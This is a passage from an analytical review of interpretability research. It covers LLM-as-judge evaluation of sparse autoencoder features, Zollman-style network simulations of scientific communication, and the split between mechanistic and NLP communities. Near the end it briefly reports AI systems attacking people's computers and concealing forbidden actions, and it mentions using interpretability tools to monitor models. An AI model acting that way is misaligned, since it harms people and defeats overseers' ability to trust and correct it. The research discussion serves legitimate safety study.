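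Cost is also a barrier, though not always a large one. The 1,250 people in the first apartment experiment received $2.50 each, or about $3,100 in total. Specialists are much harder to recruit. Rong and colleagues mention one study with 14 medical professionals and another with five radiologists. Designing a good experiment also takes knowledge of both machine learning and HCI, and few researchers have both.

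### Language models as judges

Mechanistic researchers have far more explanations to check. A sparse autoencoder can produce over 100,000 features, and each needs a description. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people each took an average of 25 minutes to identify what two features of an image model represented and predict their activations. At that rate, one person would need about 850 hours for the 4,096 features that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023.

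Researchers therefore mostly have language models describe the features and then use the descriptions to predict activations in new text, as Heap and colleagues did. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) tests each feature on ten random passages and four chosen because they activate it, and the score is the share of correct predictions. If none of the random passages activates the feature, a model that always predicts no activation gets 10 out of 14 right, or 71%, so a score of 75% would be only slightly better.

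The benchmark relies on an earlier finding that such judgments correlate with human ones. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) regard human judgment as the gold standard and consider language models valid judges only if they agree with people. In their test, a judge sees five passages, four of which activate the same feature, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 56 features, the human judges, who were the authors themselves, averaged 65%, and their scores correlated at 0.85 with those of Claude Sonnet 3.5.

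Paulo and Belrose borrowed this test from a 2009 study of topic models, which sort documents by subject. The NLP researchers who built the sparse autoencoder SPINE had already used it on word vectors in 2018. Paulo and Belrose cite both papers, so in this case they brought a method for testing explanations on people into mechanistic interpretability and credited the older research it came from.

Other teams also found that language models and people mostly agreed. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's scores differed only slightly from human scores for most of 100 features. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), three graduate students checked 100 examples, and a statistical test supported using a language model in their place. *RouterInterp* (2026) explains how some language models choose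 which of their specialised parts to use. In its small blind test, a language model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

Agreement between people and a language model can look better or worse depending on the measure. In *C²R* (2026), three people each made 450 predictions, 15 for each of 30 features. Their predictions matched the language model's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. The mismatches amount to about 12 predictions per person, and each one can change a feature's score by about 7 percentage points. If most features have similar scores, a few such changes can noticeably reorder them.

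Random samples can also miss the most important features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that the features that contributed most to a sparse autoencoder's activation were systematically harder to interpret than the rest. The ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8% of the activation for an input, even though the autoencoders had at least 4,000 features. A random sample of 100 features from a set of 4,000 would miss all ten about 78% of the time. A team could therefore find excellent agreement between people and a language model without checking any of these ten features.

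Choosing which inputs to show people carries a similar risk. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, criticise earlier human studies for testing descriptions only on the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly. They tested descriptions of neurons in image models across all inputs and developed a statistical method that needs about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy.

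These checks all test whether a description fits a feature, not whether it helps anyone predict or correct what the model does. In the experiments on apartment prices and AI advice, explanations helped people do this less than hoped.

### Tools for experts

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) points out that suitable participants for testing descriptions of neurons are hard to find, because the descriptions are meant for people who build or analyse models. Its study used 100 people from an online platform who had experience of evaluating AI systems.

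Some critics of untested explanations accept part of this argument. Suh and colleagues agree that research using explanations for scientific discovery probably doesn't need broad user tests, because specialists can check the discoveries directly. But they think such work is a small minority. Miller and colleagues never wanted a human experiment in every paper, and thought substitutes were reasonable for early-stage methods.

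The argument works well for claims about what a network computes, which researchers can test by changing its weights or activations. But they still need to test a tool on the experts who will use it. The data scientists who overlooked the planted errors were the people SHAP and InterpretML were supposed to help. Suh and colleagues also cite research showing that experts can greatly overestimate how well they understand explanation methods they helped design.

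Some papers use independent raters as a safeguard. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used 16 students without specialist knowledge to reduce the authors' influence on the ratings. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers who knew sparse autoencoders well rated 40 features without seeing the system's scores or each other's. When the ratings were reduced to pass or fail, one researcher agreed with the system on 38 features and the other on 37.

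A more demanding test would resemble the one Kaur and colleagues gave to data scientists. Researchers could plant a flaw in a language model, give some experts the feature descriptions and others only the raw activations, and see which group finds it.

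## Evidence that separation helped

Researchers who never hear about each other's work can waste effort, but they also can't copy each other's mistakes. Since 2007, philosophers have used simulations to show that scientists who share less can sometimes reach the truth more often. A more practical argument for separation is that the mechanistic interpretability community attracted people and money that older research on language models had not. But the simulations show a large benefit only under narrow conditions, and the name "mechanistic interpretability" was probably a minor cause of the community's growth.

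### Why sharing less can work better

Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, imagines four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one. They know how well the old treatment works, so they learn only from trials of the new one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one.

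Suppose the new treatment is better, but both trials go badly. Each had a 40% chance of doing so, compared with 60% if the treatment were worse. If all four researchers see both results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. None of them prefers the new treatment any more, so they stop testing it and never discover their mistake. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, their probability would have fallen to 0.56 and they would have run another trial.

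Zollman's simulations repeat this process over many rounds, using a model by the economists Bala and Goyal. Every simulated researcher follows the same rule:

1. Choose the option that seems more likely to be better.
2. Try it a fixed number of times and count the successes.
3. Update your belief using your own results and those of the researchers you have links to, then start again.

The old option succeeds half the time. The researchers know that the new one succeeds with probability p or 1 − p, where p is slightly more than half, but they don't know which. After a batch of trials of the new option, they apply Bayes' rule:

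new odds = old odds × (p ÷ (1 − p))^(successes − failures)

If p is 0.501 and a batch of 1,000 trials has only 480 successes, the result multiplies the odds that the new option is better by about 0.85. Someone who was 52% sure that it was better is now 48% sure, and goes back to the old one.

Zollman compared a ring, in which each researcher sees the results of two neighbours, with a complete network, in which everyone sees all the results. In 10,000 simulation runs at each network size, researchers in the ring reached the truth more often but much more slowly. With ten researchers, the ring succeeded in about 97% of runs and the complete network in about 89%.

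Zollman then tested every possible network of up to six researchers. Networks with fewer links were generally slower and more reliable. In a complete network of six, where everyone is linked to everyone else, about four times as many researchers changed their minds after disappointing results as in the most reliable network. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results reaches only a few researchers, so others keep testing the better option.

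Some studies of real people had similar results. Angere and Olsson (2016) review four studies, from fields including social psychology and economics, in which groups with many links between members performed worse. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes a contest in which 733 programmers wrote software to compare genetic sequences. Those who worked without communicating tried a much wider range of approaches than those who shared their intermediate results. Trying more approaches makes it less likely that everyone will get stuck on the same bad solution, though it doesn't guarantee a better one.

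### How narrow the benefit is

Zollman's researchers faced a hard problem, because the new option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. In a batch of 1,000 trials, the new option has fewer than 500 successes about 46% of the time, so misleading results are almost as common as helpful ones. If it succeeded 52.5% of the time, only about 5% of batches would be misleading.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of settings. With ten researchers and batches of 1,000 trials, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new option succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage was also smaller with more researchers or more data per round. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network was right 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%.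 The complete network reached agreement in an average of 20 rounds, and the ring in 1,977.

Sparse networks therefore help most when the options are nearly equal, the group is small and each batch of data is small. Rosenstock and colleagues never found the complete network doing better than the ring in this model, so the ring may keep a tiny advantage in other settings. But complete networks do better in some related models, such as when researchers often try the option they consider worse, or when some researchers are biased and only want to persuade everyone else.

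Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it. They would rather have some stubborn or curious researchers keep testing the unpopular option, or set stricter standards for how much evidence is enough. *Better than Best* describes another alternative, in which people copy any solution better than their own instead of all copying the best one. These remedies preserve variety without hiding anyone's results.

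Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that whatever keeps scientists working on different theories can also delay agreement on a successful one. In a later version of Zollman's model, either poor communication or stubborn researchers could keep a group from settling on a theory too early, but the two together could leave the group divided indefinitely.

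### Does interpretability research fit the model?

Mechanistic interpretability is a small field. *Reverse engineering*, a page in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100–200 people work full time on that approach. This would be a large group in the simulations, where 100 researchers almost always found the truth. But the people in the field don't all study the same question, and if only ten of them test a particular idea, that group is small enough for separation to help.

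It is harder to say whether the options are nearly equal. Some comparisons had clear winners. For example, ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did. In other comparisons, the winner depended on how researchers measured faithfulness. The simulations don't cover this problem, because everyone in them agrees on what counts as a success and errors average out over enough trials. If a circuit's score depends on whether a researcher replaces activations with zeros or with averages, running the test on more sentences won't settle which score is right.

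Small batches of data are common in studies with human participants, especially when the participants are specialists. They are less of a problem in experiments on models, where a researcher can easily run thousands of sentences. Overall, interpretability research probably meets the conditions for some questions but not for most.

The communities also look more like the "clumpy" network in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) than a ring. That network has two groups joined by a single link, and within each group every member is linked to every other. An error can still spread through a whole group, just as enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders quickly spread through the mechanistic community.

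Two such groups can still insure each other against failure. If each has an 80% chance of reaching the truth on its own, the chance that at least one will is

1 − 0.2² = 96%

Separation protects against mistakes only if the groups make them independently, which they won't if both rely on the same flawed test. The group that gets it wrong also has to hear about the other's success, so this protection works only if the separation eventually ends.

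Separation may have helped research on individual neurons. Critics in NLP were dismissing this research by 2022, but some mechanistic researchers returned to it in 2026. However, the mechanistic community had also largely moved on to sparse autoencoders in the meantime, so its separation from NLP doesn't explain the return.

A newer model suggests that what the groups share matters, as well as how much. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated the eighteenth-century dispute over combustion in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* In one theory, burning objects release a substance called phlogiston and lose mass; in the other, they absorb oxygen and gain mass. Eight simulated researchers observed how much gas a burning object took up, which both theories predicted equally well, and eight observed the change in its mass.

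When the groups told each other only what each theory predicted, the gas observers favoured phlogiston and the mass observers favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favoured oxygen. The mass observers' support hardly changed, so the exchange helped the gas observers without harming the others. The researchers in the model have only two theories and can't revise them, so the model is a demonstration and can't predict what a real field will do. But it suggests that an NLP researcher could read mechanistic papers for years and still not learn why their authors trust one method over another.

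Even people who study communication between scientists haven't solved this problem. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) reviews work from seven disciplines and finds no simple relationship between how well connected a group is and how accurate its beliefs are. One basic model in this literature, in which people adopt the view held by most of their neighbours, has many names, and Zollman notes that researchers have reinvented it "too many times to count".

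### What jargon costs other sciences

The simulations treat a link between researchers as either present or absent, but unfamiliar words can make a link less useful. In *Finding Cultural Holes*, Vilhena and colleagues (2014) measured this using the full text of papers in JSTOR, a large digital library. They identified fields from citations and counted how often each field used particular phrases.

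Their measure comes from information theory. An efficient code gives short labels to common phrases and long labels to rare ones, so each field would have its own ideal code. The team compared the average length of a message in the writer's code with its length in the reader's:

efficiency = length in the writer's code ÷ length in the reader's code

Suppose a field uses one term half the time and two others a quarter of the time each. Its best code gives them labels of 1, 2 and 2 binary digits, for an average of 1.5 digits per term. If readers in another field rarely use the first term and often use the third, their labels might be 2, 2 and 1 digits long. The first field's messages would then average 1.75 digits per term in the second field's code, so the efficiency is 1.5/1.75, or about 86%.

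Vilhena and colleagues found that efficiency fell as fields grew further apart in the citation network, but faster in some areas than in others. Jargon divided the ecological sciences sharply, while the social sciences were fairly well integrated. Vocabulary and citations are therefore partly independent, and it should be possible to measure both for interpretability research. The results don't show whether unfamiliar words discouraged people from citing each other or people who didn't read each other developed different words.

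In *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, Martínez and Mammola (2021) looked more directly at the drawbacks of specialized vocabulary. They analysed 21,486 papers on caves, a subject that draws on many disciplines. Papers with a larger share of jargon in the title and abstract received fewer citations. The title implies that jargon was the cause, but a highly technical paper may also have a smaller potential audience. For example, a study of a single family of cave beetles would probably attract few citations even if it were plainly written.

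Specialised language is a barrier in both studies, but the term "mechanistic interpretability" is an exception. Researchers outside the original community wanted to use it even though few people agreed on what it meant.

### What the mechanistic label gained

Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the mechanistic community with making interpretability popular, though they think the community ignored earlier work. Olah's new term, "mechanistic interpretability," also shielded research on circuits from the growing criticism of saliency maps, so readers who had given up on those maps had a reason to consider interpretability again.

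The new community also recruited well. NLP researchers had often struggled to find an audience before they had their own workshop and conference track. By 2024, students who hadn't yet started a doctorate were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, according to Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had become an important way into the field for people from outside machine learning. Student societies at elite universities discussed the subject over free meals.

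The name probably accounts for only part of this success. Olah introduced it in 2020, but the number of papers grew fastest several years later, after the Circuits researchers had switched from image models to language models and language models had become famous. NLP interpretability also grew quickly in the late 2010s without a new name, when transformers, a new kind of language model, began to outperform older ones. This suggests that impressive models attract people to interpretability whatever the field is called.

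Funders also had reasons beyond the label to support the work. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that developers can currently find "jailbreaks" (ways of tricking a model into breaking its rules) only by trying them out, but might be able to block all of them systematically if they could see inside the model. He also says that opacity keeps AI out of some financial and safety-critical work, where a few mistakes could be very harmful. These arguments apply equally to probes, which NLP researchers were already using. The charities that gave millions to mechanistic research were also worried about dangerous AI, so they would probably have funded similar work under another name.

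The name may have mattered more as a sign of membership. It helped newcomers find one another, but by the time NLP researchers adopted it, much of its appeal came from the jobs and grants already associated with it. Nobody seems to have isolated the name's effect. A simple test would be to show students or grant reviewers the same abstract with and without the word "mechanistic" and compare their interest.

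Separation from academic publishing is harder to defend than the separate name. Mechanistic researchers could share unfinished results quickly on blogs and forums, but they could have cited earlier NLP work in those posts.

### Attempts to rejoin the communities

Researchers from both sides began to meet more often in 2023. That year, the BlackboxNLP workshop held a panel on mechanistic interpretability, and Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic researchers to submit their work to NLP conferences. Nanda conceded that his community's growing interest in academic conferences hadn't extended to NLP venues. In 2024, he and Atticus Geiger, who had developed interchange interventions in NLP, helped organise a mechanistic interpretability workshop at a major machine-learning conference.

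Some joint work followed. The 2025 review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues had authors, including Geiger, from AI companies, universities and safety organisations, and that year's BlackboxNLP competition tested methods from both communities. But nobody seems to have studied whether the groups now cite each other more or repeat less of each other's work.

Zhang and colleagues tried to unite the methods themselves. They argue that feature attribution and the study of model components have the same structure as a third problem, data attribution, which asks how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. All three give scores to parts of something, and researchers calculate the scores in similar ways:

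| Technique | Inputs | Training examples | Model components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or change a part | Occlusion | Leave-one-out | Causal tracing |
| Use gradients | Gradient × input | GradDot | Attribution patching |
| Fit a simple linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The three problems also share some difficulties. Suppose a model can learn a fact from either of two identical training examples. If a researcher removes one and retrains the model, it still learns the fact from the other, so each example gets a score of 0. Redundant inputs and components cause the same difficulty.

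The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoids this by averaging over every order in which the parts could be added. Whichever example comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½. SHAP applied it to inputs in 2017. Ghorbani and Zou applied it to training data in 2019 and to neurons in 2020, so the same two people used it on both sides of a boundary that Zhang and colleagues want to remove. The main obstacle was computing power. Twenty training examples have more than a million possible subsets, and an exact calculation would require training a model on each one.

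Zhang and colleagues' full table also has gaps. It lists no method that scores components using second-order gradients, which measure how the gradient changes, although such methods exist for inputs and training data. A gap could be an opportunity, or the missing method could be one that nobody needs. If someone filled a gap with a method that outperformed the existing ones, that would be a clear success for the proposal.

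In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, a team of philosophers and computer scientists at the University of Copenhagen, think the confusion over "feature" comes from combining a representation's vehicle with its content. The vehicle might be a direction in a model's activations, and the content might be the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers separate the two, which lets researchers ask what a model represents separately from where it stores the representation.

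Williams and colleagues also question the search for a single correct way to divide a network into parts. A biologist can describe a nerve cell as firing, or describe the channels in its membrane that open and close when it fires. Both accounts are mechanistic, and which is more useful depends on the biologist's purpose. Likewise, an account of how a model handles grammar doesn't compete with an account of its neurons. The team therefore argues for variety without separation, and also applies the term "mechanistic interpretability" to earlier work in NLP and computer vision.

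Philosophy appears to have influenced the methods in at least one case. Causal abstraction, the framework Geiger and others developed for comparing a network with a simpler algorithm, drew partly on philosophical work about causation. The newer distinction between vehicle and content might also be useful, but Williams and colleagues don't give an example of an experiment it improved.

### A change in what counts as progress

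In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe warned that AI safety researchers might lose faith in mechanistic interpretability and take some of its people and money with them. The two best-known company teams have since changed direction, although they still study the insides of models. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving practical safety problems and measuring the results.

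Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly wanted to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic science.

Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the systems were "thinking". Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while tools that translate internal activity into text look more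 promising. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Under the new priorities, a method succeeds if it catches or explains bad behaviour. This standard is closer to DARPA's practical aims for XAI than to Olah and colleagues' original test for circuits. It also makes a method's origins less important, since researchers can compare how well a probe from NLP and a sparse autoencoder detect the same behaviour.

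However, influential teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from full reverse engineering within about a year of each other. In Zollman's simulations, a group that abandons an option stops collecting the evidence that could change its mind. If the two teams are wrong about reverse engineering, researchers at universities and smaller companies who keep working on it are the most likely to find out.
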